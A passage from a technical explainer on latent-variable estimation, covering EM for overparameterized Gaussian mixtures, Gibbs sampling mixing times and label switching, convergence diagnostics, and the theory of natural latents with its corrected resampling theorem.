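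Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel (2026), in *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, traced the slowdown to the shape of the loss. In the example with two components, moving both centers by s in the same direction raises the loss by s²/2, but moving them apart by s each raises it by only about s⁴/4. For s = 0.1, these increases are 0.005 and 0.000025. The loss is therefore shaped like a ravine with steep walls and an almost flat floor. Gradient steps reach the floor quickly, then move slowly along it because the slope there is small.

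Their remedy is to insert an occasional long step. Polyak's rule sets the step size to the current loss, minus the lowest possible loss, divided by the squared length of the gradient. On the function y⁴ the gradient is 4y³, so the step moves y by

(y⁴ / 16y⁶) · 4y³ = y/4.

A long step removes a quarter of y's remaining distance to zero, however small that distance is. The step can leave the floor of the ravine, but a few ordinary gradient steps then bring the centers back to it. Wang and colleagues prove that near a solution this method converges at an almost geometric rate, provided the fitted components near each true center have the right total weight. If the total is slightly off, the loss stalls at roughly the square of the mismatch.

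This removes most of the slowdown in theory, but only for the population version and with the weights frozen during the last phase. Wang and colleagues leave finite samples and unfrozen weights for future work. Their loss is also the divergence from the true mixture, which is available in a simulation but would have to be estimated from real data.

### The cost in accuracy

With finite data, extra components also make the estimates less accurate. Dwivedi, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM*, fitted two components with centers θ and −θ and known weights to n observations from a single d-dimensional Gaussian. If the weights are unequal, EM gets to within order (d/n)^(1/2) of the correct answer, θ = 0, after about log(n/d) steps. If they are equal, it gets only to within order (d/n)^(1/4), after about (n/d)^(1/2) steps. Ignoring constants,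 with 10,000 observations in one dimension, the error is 0.01 for unequal weights and 0.1 for equal weights. Halving the error takes four times as much data in the unequal case and sixteen times as much in the equal case.

The reason is that only unequal weights shift the mean of the mixture. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the mean is 0.4θ, so the sample mean gives a direct estimate of θ. With equal weights, the mean is zero whatever θ is, and θ affects only the variance, which is 1 + θ². Suppose the true θ is zero. In a sample of 10,000, the variance is typically off by 0.014. If it is too high by that amount, EM fits two separate groups with θ² = 0.014, or θ of about 0.12. If it is too low, EM correctly returns zero.

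Estimation gets worse if the spread is also unknown, because the model can move the centers apart and reduce the spread to compensate, leaving the distribution almost unchanged. *Sharp Analysis of Expectation-Maximization for Weakly Identifiable Models* (Dwivedi, Wainwright and colleagues, 2019) showed that in one dimension the error in θ is of order n^(−1/8), or about 0.3 for 10,000 observations. In two or more dimensions with one shared spread, the rate returns to (d/n)^(1/4), because the centers move apart in only one direction while the spread shrinks in every direction.

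Luo and Hashemi (2025), in *Characterizing Evolution in Expectation-Maximization Estimates for Overspecified Mixed Linear Regression*, found the same contrast between balanced and unbalanced weights when fitting two regression models to data that need only one. When the weights are unknown, the speed of convergence depends on whether the first guess for them is balanced. Their analysis covers only two components, and they describe extending it to more as a remaining challenge.

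All these errors concern the components rather than the overall distribution. In the balanced example, θ = 0.12 changes the distribution by a divergence of only about 0.00005. This barely affects predictions of wing length, but anyone who interprets the two components as subspecies will infer a division that doesn't exist.

If a model has too many components, even a perfect fit doesn't determine them, because it can split one group among identical components in any proportion, as with hidden classes. Zhou and colleagues write that gradient EM prunes redundant centers automatically, but their theorem guarantees this only for centers that don't reach a true center. When Wang and colleagues fitted 20 components to three groups and ran 50 iterations, more than three components usually still had weights above 1%, especially in low dimensions.

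The number of active components isn't a reliable estimate of the number of groups, a problem that may also affect the surplus latents of sparse autoencoders. We can merge components whose centers nearly coincide, but in a finite sample, duplicates of the same group may be of order n^(−1/4) apart, so the merging threshold has to be wider than the usual sampling error. A two-round version of EM by Dasgupta and Schulman starts with too many centers and prunes the surplus between rounds. Jin and colleagues report that it works for separations of order d^(1/4) or more.

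### Methods that don't search locally

Other methods compute the centers from averages over the data and so don't need a starting guess. The oldest is Karl Pearson's method of moments from the 1890s, which chooses the parameters so that the model's average powers of x match those in the sample. For two equal groups with centers ±μ and spread 1, the average of x² is 1 + μ², so

μ = √(average of x² − 1).

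The method has no bad local maximum to get stuck in. But when there is only one group, it has the same n^(−1/4) error as EM, because the data then contain little information about μ.

With more groups in several dimensions, second moments aren't enough. After we subtract the known contribution of the noise, they give Σᵢ wᵢμᵢμᵢᵀ, where wᵢ is the weight of group i, and this leaves the same rotational ambiguity as factor analysis. Tensor methods remove it with third moments, which give

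Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ ⊗ μᵢ ⊗ μᵢ,

a three-dimensional table whose entries are weighted averages of products of three coordinates of the centers. If the centers are linearly independent, only one set of centers and weights matches both the second and the third moments, and linear algebra can find it. Three groups on a line never satisfy this condition, so this method can't solve Jin and colleagues' first example.

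Spectral methods use second moments to find the low-dimensional subspace in which the centers lie, project the data onto it to remove much of the noise, and then cluster the result. According to Zhou and colleagues' survey, the best guarantees for these methods require a separation of order m^(1/4) for m groups. Algorithms based on higher moments come close to √(log m), the smallest separation at which any method can succeed with polynomially many samples. Other algorithms require almost no separation, but their running time or sample size grows exponentially with m, and a matching lower bound shows this is unavoidable.

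Most people still use EM, although several of these guarantees are much stronger than anything known for it. High moments take a lot of data to estimate because a few extreme observations dominate them. A value of 10, for example, adds 1,000 to a sum of cubes. Jin and colleagues add that maximum likelihood tolerates small errors in the model, which matters because real groups are never exactly Gaussian. They recommend using a moment method for a rough first estimate and then running EM from there.

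## Gibbs sampling: convergence to a distribution over latents

Gibbs sampling alternates between latents and parameters as EM does, but it draws each at random instead of computing an average or a maximum. This produces a long series of guesses in which, in the long run, each possible answer appears in proportion to its probability given the data. EM returns a single estimate, which does not show how many other answers fit the data almost as well.

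### Redrawing one unknown at a time

We need a prior to assign probabilities to the parameters. For the two bird subspecies with known spread σ, each mean could have a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 10σ². Each sweep of the sampler has two steps. The first computes each bird's membership probabilities from the current means, as EM does, but then uses those probabilities to assign the bird at random entirely to one group. The second draws a new mean for each group. If a group has n birds with average x̄, its new mean comes from a bell curve with center nx̄/(n + 0.1) and variance σ²/(n + 0.1). For 100 birds with an average of 1.2 and σ = 1, the new mean is typically within about 0.1 of 1.2. *Bayesian Inference on Mixtures of Distributions* (Lee, Marin and colleagues, 2008) describes the general version, which also redraws the groups' weights and spread.

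The prior has to be a proper distribution. A flat prior over the whole line has infinite total weight, and because some assignments leave a group without any birds, the posterior does too. The sampler then has no distribution to converge to, although a program might run for a long time without showing any problem.

A short calculation shows why redrawing works. Let π(x, y) be the target distribution of two unknowns, and suppose the current pair already has this distribution. If we redraw x from its distribution given y, the probability of ending at (x′, y) is

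Σₓ π(x, y) π(x′|y) = π(y) π(x′|y) = π(x′, y).

So the redraw leaves π unchanged. The same holds for redrawing y, and for any number of unknowns.

With finitely many states, convergence from other starts needs two more conditions. The sampler must be irreducible, meaning that it can get from any state to any other, and aperiodic, meaning that it isn't restricted to visiting certain states only at, say, even-numbered steps. A Gibbs sampler is normally aperiodic because a redraw can return the current value. These conditions are enough because we can run a second copy of the sampler that starts from π. The two copies have some chance of meeting within a fixed number of steps, so they eventually meet, and from then on we can use the same random draws for both. The second copy has distribution π at every step, so the first copy's distribution must approach π.

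In Gibbs sampling, the distribution of the state converges, but the sampled values keep changing. For the bag of coins flipped only once, EM returns its starting guess, while a converged Gibbs sampler moves among all the pairs of biases that fit equally well, so its output shows the ambiguity.

### Two bits that nearly always agree

Suppose the unknowns are two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree with probability 1 − ε. A sweep redraws the second bit given the first and then the first given the second. Each redrawn bit copies the other with probability 1 − ε, and the first bit changes if exactly one of the two redraws fails to copy. This happens with probability

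2ε(1 − ε).

At ε = 0.001, the first bit therefore keeps its value for about 500 sweeps at a time. After t sweeps, it equals its starting value with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)²ᵗ, which falls below 0.51 after about 980 sweeps. A run of 10,000 sweeps contains only about 20 switches, and its average for the first bit is typically off by 0.11, about the same error as the average of 20 independent draws.

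At ε = 0, the sampler never leaves its starting value. Each redraw is still exact and leaves the target distribution unchanged, but the sampler is no longer irreducible.

Weak ties can have the same effect if there are many of them. Suppose a bit Q has n votes, each of which agrees with Q with probability 0.6. If we redraw all the votes given Q and then redraw Q given the votes, Q nearly always keeps its value, because most of the new votes agree with it. With 100 votes, Q changes about once in 30 sweeps, and with 1,000 votes, about once in eight billion. *Rapidly Mixing Gibbs Sampling for a Class of Factor Graphs* (2015) proves an exponential lower bound on the mixing time of a similar voting model, in which every vote shifts the log-odds of Q by a fixed amount. For two rules that give large majorities less influence, the paper's lower bound is only of order n log n updates of a single variable.

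### Label switching

The posterior for the birds has two peaks of equal height, one with means near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1), because swapping the group labels doesn't change the posterior. With J groups there are J! such peaks. A sampler that has converged spends equal time at each, so the samples of every component's mean have the same average. Here that average is 0, which isn't close to the mean of either subspecies.

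Clearly separated components can therefore be a bad sign. Lee and colleagues fitted three components to a standard set of galaxy speeds, and the components stayed clearly apart over 10,000 sweeps because the sampler had visited only one of the six labellings. Under a quick test that they credit to Celeux and colleagues, a sampler hasn't converged if its output distinguishes between the components.

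An early remedy was to require the means to be in increasing order. But if two groups have the same mean and spreads of 1 and 5, sorting by mean puts the narrow group first about half the time, so both components get an average spread of about 3, which fits neither group. Lee and colleagues explain that an ordering rule tends to cut through several peaks and can put the average where the posterior is very low. They recommend running the sampler without constraints and then relabelling each draw by reordering its components to match the draw with the highest posterior probability as closely as possible. Some quantities, such as how often two particular birds share a group, can be estimated without relabelling.

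Statisticians disagree about whether staying within one labelling is harmful. Geweke argued in 2007 that it makes inference easier, and that critics had shown no failures beyond the missing copies. Lee and colleagues reply that with many components the peaks overlap, so nobody can be sure the sampler has stayed within one labelling. They also cite mixtures of two Gaussians whose components are not interchangeable, where the sampler gets stuck at a minor peak. For instance, with the weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, the heavier component can settle on the smaller group, as it did under EM.

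Geweke is right that a sampler can safely miss peaks that are exact copies of the one it has found, with only the labels swapped. We could shuffle the labels at random after every sweep, which would leave the posterior unchanged and make all the component averages equal, but we would learn nothing new about the birds. The sampler would also pass Celeux's test without having converged in any useful sense. Missing a peak is harmful when it differs by more than its labels, and a sampler that never leaves its first peak provides no evidence about whether such peaks exist.

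The sampler can also get stuck when a component has only a few birds and a very small spread, because it then hardly ever moves a bird in or out. This is similar to EM collapsing onto a single bird. In theory the error still shrinks geometrically, but the rate can be so slow that the sampler needs an enormous number of sweeps to escape.

### How long convergence takes

The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution of the state is within a small distance of the target. The usual distance is total variation, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

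When there is more than one peak, more data usually slow mixing. To swap the two bird groups, the sampler must pass through guesses in which their means nearly coincide. If the true means are −1 and 1 and σ = 1, the likelihood of such a guess is typically about 26 times lower than at the peaks with 20 birds, and about 10¹⁴ times lower with 200. *Lower Bounds for the Gibbs Sampler over Mixtures of Gaussians* (Tosh and Dasgupta, 2014) proves lower bounds on the mixing time for mixtures with a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over sets of proportions.

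When biologists search DNA for short recurring patterns, each peak of the distribution is a candidate pattern, so the peaks differ by more than names. *Convergence rate of Markov chain methods for genomic motif discovery* (2013) shows that the sampler for this problem satisfies a very strong convergence condition, yet often slows down exponentially with the length of the sequence. This happens whenever the data contain more than one true pattern, as they typically do. In practice, people use the sampler only to find peaks, not to estimate how probable they are.

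Jonasson (2026), in *The mixing time of Mean-Field Gibbs-Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*, gives a sharp contrast between fast and slow cases. The theorems apply to samplers that we can describe by a fixed number of proportions, such as the share of heads and of tails currently assigned to each kind of coin. Redrawing one of n labels changes these proportions by an amount of order 1/n. Suppose the average movement leads from everywhere to a single attracting point, and that near this point each step removes a fraction c/n of the remaining distance. Random fluctuations keep the sampler about 1/√n away in any case, so it only has to shrink its distance from order 1 to order 1/√n, which takes about

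(n/2c) log n

steps. For a million labels, log n is about 14, so this is 7/c sweeps. If there is a second attracting point, the mixing time is at least eᵃⁿ for some a > 0.

The first case applies to the bag of coins if we know the two biases but not the proportions of the two kinds. Suppose the bag holds equal numbers of each kind, the prior is weak, and the sampler doesn't start with an extreme assignment. For biases of 0.9 and 0.1, Jonasson's formula gives 0.78 n log n steps, or about 7 sweeps for 10,000 flips. For 0.55 and 0.45, it gives 50 n log n, or about 460 sweeps. So the sampler, like EM, is slow when the data contain little information about the latents. If the two biases are equal, the data don't determine the proportions, and Jonasson expects a mixing time of order n² under a weak prior.

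In some models, the number of sweeps needed for convergence doesn't grow with the data. Suppose patients come from J hospitals, each hospital has its own recovery rate, and the rates come from a distribution with unknown parameters. Ascolani and Zanella (2023), in *Dimension-free mixing times of Gibbs samplers for Bayesian hierarchical models*, proved that for a broad class of such two-level models the mixing time stays bounded as J grows. Since the computation per sweep is proportional to J, so is the total computation. Known results suggest that the computation required by popular gradient-based samplers grows faster than J.

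The proof first reduces the problem to a fixed size. The hospital rates affect the shared parameters only through a few summaries, such as their average and spread. As J grows, the rescaled joint posterior of these summaries and the shared parameters approaches a Gaussian, and the sampler behaves increasingly like a Gibbs sampler for that Gaussian. The result requires the distribution of the rates to belong to the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian. It also requires a warm start, meaning that the starting distribution gives no event more than a fixed multiple of its target probability. Under these conditions, the result holds with high probability for randomly generated data. The argument doesn't cover a mixture with interchangeable components, because its posterior has several peaks.

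A Gibbs sampler can still be slow when the posterior has a single peak. *Mixing times of data-augmentation Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional probit regression* (2025) includes an example with one coefficient and n latent scores, one for each yes-or-no observation. Given the scores, the coefficient has a variance of about 1/n, but its variance under the whole posterior is at least of order 1/log n. Each redraw therefore moves the coefficient only a small fraction of the way across the posterior, and the sampler needs at least about n/log n sweeps.

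Some general theorems make assumptions about the shape of the target distribution. *A mixing time bound for Gibbs sampling from log-smooth log-concave distributions* (2024) proves rapid mixing when the log density is smooth and curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. *Mixing Time Bounds for the Gibbs Sampler under Isoperimetry* (2025) replaces this condition with Poincaré or log-Sobolev inequalities, which roughly require that the target has no severe bottleneck. Some distributions that are not log-concave satisfy these inequalities.

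Worst-case mixing times can also be too pessimistic. Suppose a minor peak has a probability of one in a million, and the sampler leaves it with probability 1/1,000 per step. In equilibrium, as much probability flows into the peak as out of it, so a sampler outside the peak enters it only about once in a billion steps. A run that starts elsewhere will almost certainly miss the peak, but the resulting error is only one in a million. Atchadé (2019), in *Approximate spectral gaps for Markov chains mixing times in high dimensions*, uses this idea to discount small sets. One result is that, under conditions on the data, a Gibbs sampler that selects which of p variables belong in a regression has a mixing time polynomial in p from a good start. This argument doesn't help if the missed peak holds half the probability.

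### Topic models

Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA) is a widely used model of the topics in a collection of documents. Each topic is a distribution over words, and each document mixes the topics in its own proportions. Every word in a document has a hidden topic label, and the usual Gibbs sampler redraws these labels one at a time.

In *Slow mixing for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (*Statistics & Probability Letters*, 2017), Jonasson studied two documents of m words each, with two topics and a vocabulary of two words. One vocabulary word makes up 30% of one document and 60% of the other. Jonasson concluded that the mixing time grows exponentially with m, but called that claim erroneous in a corrected version from November 2017, *Fast mixing for Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. The corrected theorem, for the same case with uniform priors, bounds the mixing time by order m² log m from all starting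 states except a set with posterior probability m⁻¹⁰.

The sampler can drift between the two assignments that the first version described as traps, one in which each topic consists of a single word and one in which each document has its own topic. The first version's proof showed only that changing one count at a time lowers the posterior probability. The corrected version shows that both assignments are corners, up to the naming of the topics, of a surface of assignments that are equally probable to leading order. The sampler can move along this surface by changing several counts together.

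The new title is also broader than the theorem, which covers only two documents and two words. The bound makes sense only if swapping the two topics' names counts as no change, because a sampler can make that swap only by passing through states where both topics have similar word probabilities, and those states are exponentially improbable. Fast mixing also doesn't produce a unique pair of topics. The data supply two numbers, 30% and 60%, while the model has four unknowns (each document's share of the first topic and each topic's share of the first word), so a converged sampler draws from a whole surface of solutions that fit the data.

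For larger collections, *Rapid mixing in unimodal landscapes and efficient simulated annealing for multimodal distributions* (2021) shows that the mixing time is exponential if the posterior's limiting shape has more than one local maximum. Jonasson's 2026 paper proves mixing in order n log n steps when the topics are known and only the documents' topic proportions are unknown. When both are unknown, the mixing time depends on whether the posterior has peaks that differ by more than a relabeling of the topics, which nobody has settled in general. The analysis also lets the strength of the priors grow with the collection, whereas practitioners normally keep it fixed.

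### Redrawing several unknowns together

If we redrew the two bits as a pair, every sweep would give an independent draw, even at ε = 0. Blocked samplers do the same with groups of strongly dependent unknowns.

Swanson (2024), in *Blocked Gibbs Sampling for Improved Convergence in Finite Mixture Models*, found such a group in Gaussian mixtures with unknown means and spreads. The group is a pair of outliers that lie close together, far from both components. When one outlier joins a component, the component's mean shifts towards the pair and its spread widens, which makes the other outlier more likely to join too. Swanson proves that the correlation between the outliers' labels approaches 1 as both components move away from them at comparable rates. A sampler that redraws one label at a time therefore takes a very long time to move the pair to the other component. In simulations, redrawing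 the two labels jointly made successive draws much less alike and improved the clustering.

Computation limits the block size, because a block of B labels has Kᴮ possible values when there are K components. Two labels and two components give 4 values, but ten labels and three components give 59,049. Larger blocks are feasible when the model has a convenient structure. *Blocking Collapsed Gibbs Sampler for Latent Dirichlet Allocation Models* (2016) reports substantial improvements over the one-at-a-time sampler for topic models. Updating a few outliers as a block still won't move the sampler between two peaks that differ in hundreds of labels.

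Tempering instead helps the sampler cross the valley between the peaks. It runs extra copies of the sampler on a flattened posterior, for example the density raised to the power 0.1, and exchanges states between the copies. For 200 birds, flattening the likelihood this way reduces the peak-to-valley ratio from 10¹⁴ to about 26.

### What diagnostics detect

The effective sample size estimates how many independent draws a run is equivalent to, based on the correlation between successive draws. For 10,000 sweeps of the two-bit sampler at ε = 0.001, it is about 20. But the estimate is useful only if the bits switch values during the run. In a run of 100 sweeps, the first bit has an 82% chance of never changing, in which case the output looks like that of a sampler whose target has only one value.

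Comparing several runs, or chains, from different starts is a stronger check. The Gelman–Rubin statistic is

R̂ = √((n − 1)/n + V/W),

where n is the length of each chain, W is the average variance within a chain, and V is the variance of the chains' means. A value near 1 means that the chains agree. Suppose a posterior has peaks at −10 and 10, each with variance 1. If two chains sit at each peak, V is 133 and R̂ is about 11.6, a clear warning. If all four chains sit at the same peak, R̂ is close to 1.

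Random starts don't rule this out, because a peak can have a high posterior probability and still be hard to reach. If only 10% of starts lead to a peak, all four chains miss it with probability 66%, even if it holds half of the posterior probability. Getting the probability of missing it below 5% takes 29 chains.

Label switching can also cause false alarms. Two chains with different labellings give different means for the components, although their answers are equivalent. Computing R̂ for the likelihood avoids this because the likelihood doesn't depend on the labels, but it can't distinguish different solutions that fit equally well. Quantities such as how often two particular birds share a group can distinguish them, provided that at least one chain has reached each solution.

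## Natural latents: finding shared information by resampling

A Gibbs sampler that cannot leave its starting region is unsuitable for estimating probabilities, but what it preserves of its starting state can be informative. If two bits always agree, for example, resampling each one given the other never changes the value they share. A theory of when different observers must arrive at the same latent variable grew partly out of this observation.

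*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same joint distribution to two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of rolls of a loaded die. The agents may still explain the rolls differently. Alice's latent could be the probability of each face, and Bob's the size and position of a lead weight inside the die. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob has chosen. Classical identifiability theorems compare settings of a single model, whereas Bob may use any model whose latent fully explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

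### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent's value. Redundancy means that we can compute the latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

The main theorem is that any redundant latent R is a function of any mediating latent M. Redundancy means that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So R has a single value for each value of M.

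If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and since Bob's latent mediates, hers is a function of his. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only by a recoding.

No other latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because conditioning on either one makes the two observations independent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be computable from each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

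Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the approximate version matters more. Let H(R|M) be the average uncertainty about R, in bits, that remains once we know M, and let I(X₁;X₂|M) be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share given M. Then

H(R|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂).

The first term is the mediation error and the other two are redundancy errors. To see why the bound holds, suppose we know M and then learn X₁. At most H(R|X₁) bits of uncertainty about R remain, so we only need to bound how much we learned about R from X₁. That information is either also about X₂, in which case the first term bounds it, or about the part of R that X₂ doesn't determine, in which case the last term bounds it.

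Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The first batch determines this majority side exactly, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. Because the flips are independent given the bias, knowing the bias also leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. The majority side is redundant but not natural, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. A coin that lands mostly heads may do so 55% or 95% of the time, and the first batch helps predict which rate the second will show.

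### Two batches of 500 rolls

For 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, the natural latent is approximately the die's bias. If the probability of a six is 0.3 and the rolls are split into two batches of 500, the frequency of sixes in each batch is typically within about 0.02 of that probability, so both batches give nearly the same estimate. Given the bias, the batches are independent. The odds of each face carry the same information as its probability, so recording them instead gives an equivalent latent. The lead weight in the die also determines the bias, but a description of the weight may include details that never affect the rolls.

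No finite number of rolls determines a bias exactly. We could round the bias, but coarser rounding leaves more of the dependence between batches unexplained, even though it makes them agree on the rounded value more often. Or we could weaken redundancy and require only that once we know one batch, the other adds no information about the latent. A latent that meets this weaker condition and mediation is called a stochastic natural latent, and one that meets the original conditions is called deterministic.

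We can calculate how good the approximation is for the coin. Two batches of 500 flips share about 3.4 bits of information. Once we know the first batch, the second still adds about half a bit about the bias, because doubling the data reduces the error by a factor of √2. This half bit remains with longer batches, but it becomes smaller relative to the shared information, which rises to about 6.7 bits for batches of 50,000.

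### What a stuck sampler remembers

Exact natural latents exist only in special cases. Suppose two friends at the same café each independently order a random cold drink on hot days and a random hot drink on cold days. You can tell from either order whether the day is hot or cold, and the orders are independent given the weather, so the weather is a natural latent. In a table with one friend's orders as rows and the other's as columns, the possible pairs form two separate blocks, and the latent is the block's label.

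Suppose that either friend occasionally orders tea on a hot day. The friends can then order one cold and one hot drink, which joins the two blocks. The only label that can still be worked out from either order alone is one that never varies, and it can't explain why the orders usually match. More generally, if every combination of values is possible, an exact natural latent exists only when the observations are independent, and then it is a constant.

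A Gibbs sampler finds these blocks automatically. If the friends never make exceptions, redrawing one order given the other always returns a drink of the same temperature, so the sampler never leaves its block. Wentworth's earlier essay, *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, proposed a general definition of shared, or redundant, information as the information about the starting values that survives after a Gibbs sampler has run on many variables for a long time. For example, if the variables are tiny patches of a spinning gear, the rotation speed survives because the other patches still reveal it, while the vibration of individual atoms is lost.

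A quantity that changes only slowly under resampling is also a candidate latent. Suppose we measure a stick 10,000 times with a typical error of 1 centimeter, then alternately redraw its length and all the measurements. Each sweep shifts the length by about 0.014 centimeters in a random direction, so after 100 sweeps it has moved only about 0.14 centimeters. After 10,000 sweeps it has moved about 1.4 centimeters, more than the error of a single measurement. Whether the length stays nearly unchanged therefore depends on the number of sweeps relative to the number of measurements.

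Surviving resampling is a weaker property than being redundant across separate parts. Suppose three switches are wired so that an even number of them are always on. Any two switches determine the third, so resampling a switch never changes it. Yet one switch alone gives no information about another.

### Redrawing every part once

A later construction replaces the long run with a single round. For three batches of 500 rolls, it works as follows:

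1. Set the first batch aside, and draw a bias at random from those that the other two batches make plausible, in proportion to their probability.
2. Generate 500 new rolls with that bias.
3. Do the same for the second and third batches, always starting from the original rolls and drawing a new bias each time.
4. Take all 1,500 new rolls together as the latent, X′.

The new rolls keep what the batches had in common, and fresh noise replaces the rest. The same procedure works for any joint distribution because it only requires sampling each part given the others. Nobody has to guess beforehand that the latent is a bias.

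Suppose there are three or more parts, and some latent has mediation error ε_med and stochastic redundancy error ε_red. Then the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red, and its mediation error is no larger than its redundancy error. So if either error of X′ is large, no natural latent has very small errors of both kinds.

In a test with 24 noisy measurements of one Gaussian number, the true number had a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 2.14 bits. For X′, which was computed without using the true number, the errors were 0.001 and 2.13 bits. The redundancy error is large because one measurement gives much less information about the number than all 24 do. Grouping the measurements into two batches of 12 reduces the true number's redundancy error to 0.49 bits.

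### A false theorem and its repair

With only two parts, a natural approach is to start from a latent Λ that both parts describe almost equally well and redraw it using X₂ alone. The new latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) offered a proof that the new latent's error on the other condition is at most nine times the larger of the original errors.

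The theorem is false. Its proof scaled all the errors down and then used an approximation for distributions that are close together, which requires the ratios between their probabilities to be near 1. But the scaling shrinks the probabilities as well as their differences, so the ratios don't change. For example, scaling probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 down a hundredfold gives 0.0002 and 0.0001, and the first is still twice the second. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found this mistake after discovering a counterexample, and then found other counterexamples in which the error grows by an unlimited factor. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical search but had taken them for rounding errors. They estimated a greater than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory.

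Resampling can make the error much larger. For example, suppose one component in a trillion is faulty, and an alarm goes off for every faulty component and for equally many good ones. Let Λ be whether the component is faulty. Inspecting the component (X₁) determines Λ, and the alarm (X₂) leaves one bit of uncertainty for two components in a trillion, so the error is 2 bits per trillion components. If we redraw Λ from the alarm alone, we toss a coin whenever the alarm goes off, so some good components are now labeled "faulty". Such a label has a probability near zero given only the inspection result, but one half given that the alarm went off. The alarm therefore adds a lot of information about the new label, and the error rises to about 20 bits per trillion. The error grows by a larger factor when faults are even rarer.

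In October 2025 Lorell proved that resampling does work if we measure errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. An event's probability under either distribution is at most twice its average probability, so rare events can't produce very large ratios. Each error of the redrawn latent is then at most five times the sum of the original latent's three errors. The guarantee for X′ with three or more parts uses a different argument, which the counterexamples don't affect.

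The false theorem had also supported a more important claim, that a good stochastic natural latent always implies a comparably good deterministic one. The exact case is easy. If we attach an unrelated coin toss to the kind of day at the café, the result is still a stochastic natural latent, and we can drop the coin toss to get a deterministic one. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) tried to extend this to the approximate case by redrawing the latent, improving it until no error could fall without another rising, and merging values that predict the same thing. The proof failed because its first step relied on the false theorem. Wentworth and Lorell had built *Natural Latents* around deterministic latents partly because they trusted this result, as the post announcing the paper explains. The paper's own theorems about Alice and Bob don't depend on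 it, but without it they might have applied to far fewer cases.

Gillen and Harwood kept looking for a proof. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent's error was always within a factor of two of the stochastic latent's. Harwood also noted in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that any function of X₁ and X₂ satisfies deterministic redundancy with errors of at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). These bounds are useful only when the two observations nearly determine each other.

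In August 2026 Lorell used AI models to prove the claim for two observations with finitely many values, and the proof checker Lean verified the proof. The deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic latent's. Others soon reduced the constant to 96 with the help of AI models, and extended the result to more than two observations. A stronger version, which doesn't allow the mediation error to increase, is false. A stochastic latent can reveal one of two correlated bits 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, which explains a little of their dependence while adding little to its other errors, but a deterministic latent can't reveal a bit only occasionally.

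A constant of 96 is still too large for many practical uses. For two batches of 500 coin flips, the bias has a total stochastic error of about one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. A constant latent, which carries no information, already has an error of 3.4 bits.

### Objections and open problems

Wentworth's essay claims that parts of a system that are far apart become independent given everything the repeated sampler conserves. The proof is only a sketch, and the theorem is about infinitely many variables, which is a serious limitation for a theory of everyday concepts. If "window" means whatever we could still infer about one window from all the others, the theorem doesn't apply, because there are only finitely many windows. We also can't assume that a very large finite system behaves almost like the infinite one, because the shared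 information in the infinite system need not be the limit of the shared information in larger and larger finite systems. Wentworth has acknowledged underestimating how hard it would be to extend the theorem to finite systems. The later theorems about natural latents address part of this objection, because they hold for two observations and have explicit error terms.

Another gap is that an observer may not be able to easily summarize what each observation contributes to the information connecting distant parts of a system, even if there is only a little of that information. Wentworth has accepted this criticism too. If we relax the definition enough to include windows and trees, there may be a great many natural abstractions, and a mind's architecture, training and goals could determine which of them it uses.

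Whether a natural latent exists also depends on how the observations are divided into parts. Suppose two weather stations are in the same valley and a third is far away. All three reveal the season, but the two in the valley also share local weather. A mediating latent has to include the local weather, and the distant station can't reveal it, so the three stations together have no natural latent, though the two in the valley may well have one. A comment on the 2025 proof attempt suggests recording which groups of observations determine each latent, instead of requiring every part to determine it. The theorem about Alice and Bob assumes that they agree on the division into parts and make identical predictions for those parts. The predictions of two separately trained neural networks would match only approximately.

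Finding a natural latent in a sample is harder than defining one. If the observations are detailed photographs, no photograph occurs twice, so each X₁ appears with exactly one X₂ and every pair forms its own block. The exact natural latent of the sample is then the pair's position in the list, a degenerate latent that fits single data points. Avoiding this requires a model of the distribution that generalizes beyond the sample, and the latent can only be as good as that model.

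Stochastic latents are easier to test for. One can look for three variables in a data set, each of which makes the other two independent, and then treat any of them as a latent for the other two. Computation is also a problem for large models. Wentworth estimated in his essay that his method was still too slow for them, although they are the most likely to give interesting results.

Even a perfect natural latent would specify only what information two agents share, not how either agent encodes it. A network could store the die's bias along a single direction in its activations or scramble it across thousands of neurons, and either encoding would satisfy the theorem.

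## Learning a sparse dictionary: uniqueness and starting points

Unlike the theory of natural latents, dictionary learning assumes a specific encoding, the same sparse sum of atoms that sparse autoencoders use:

x = Dz.

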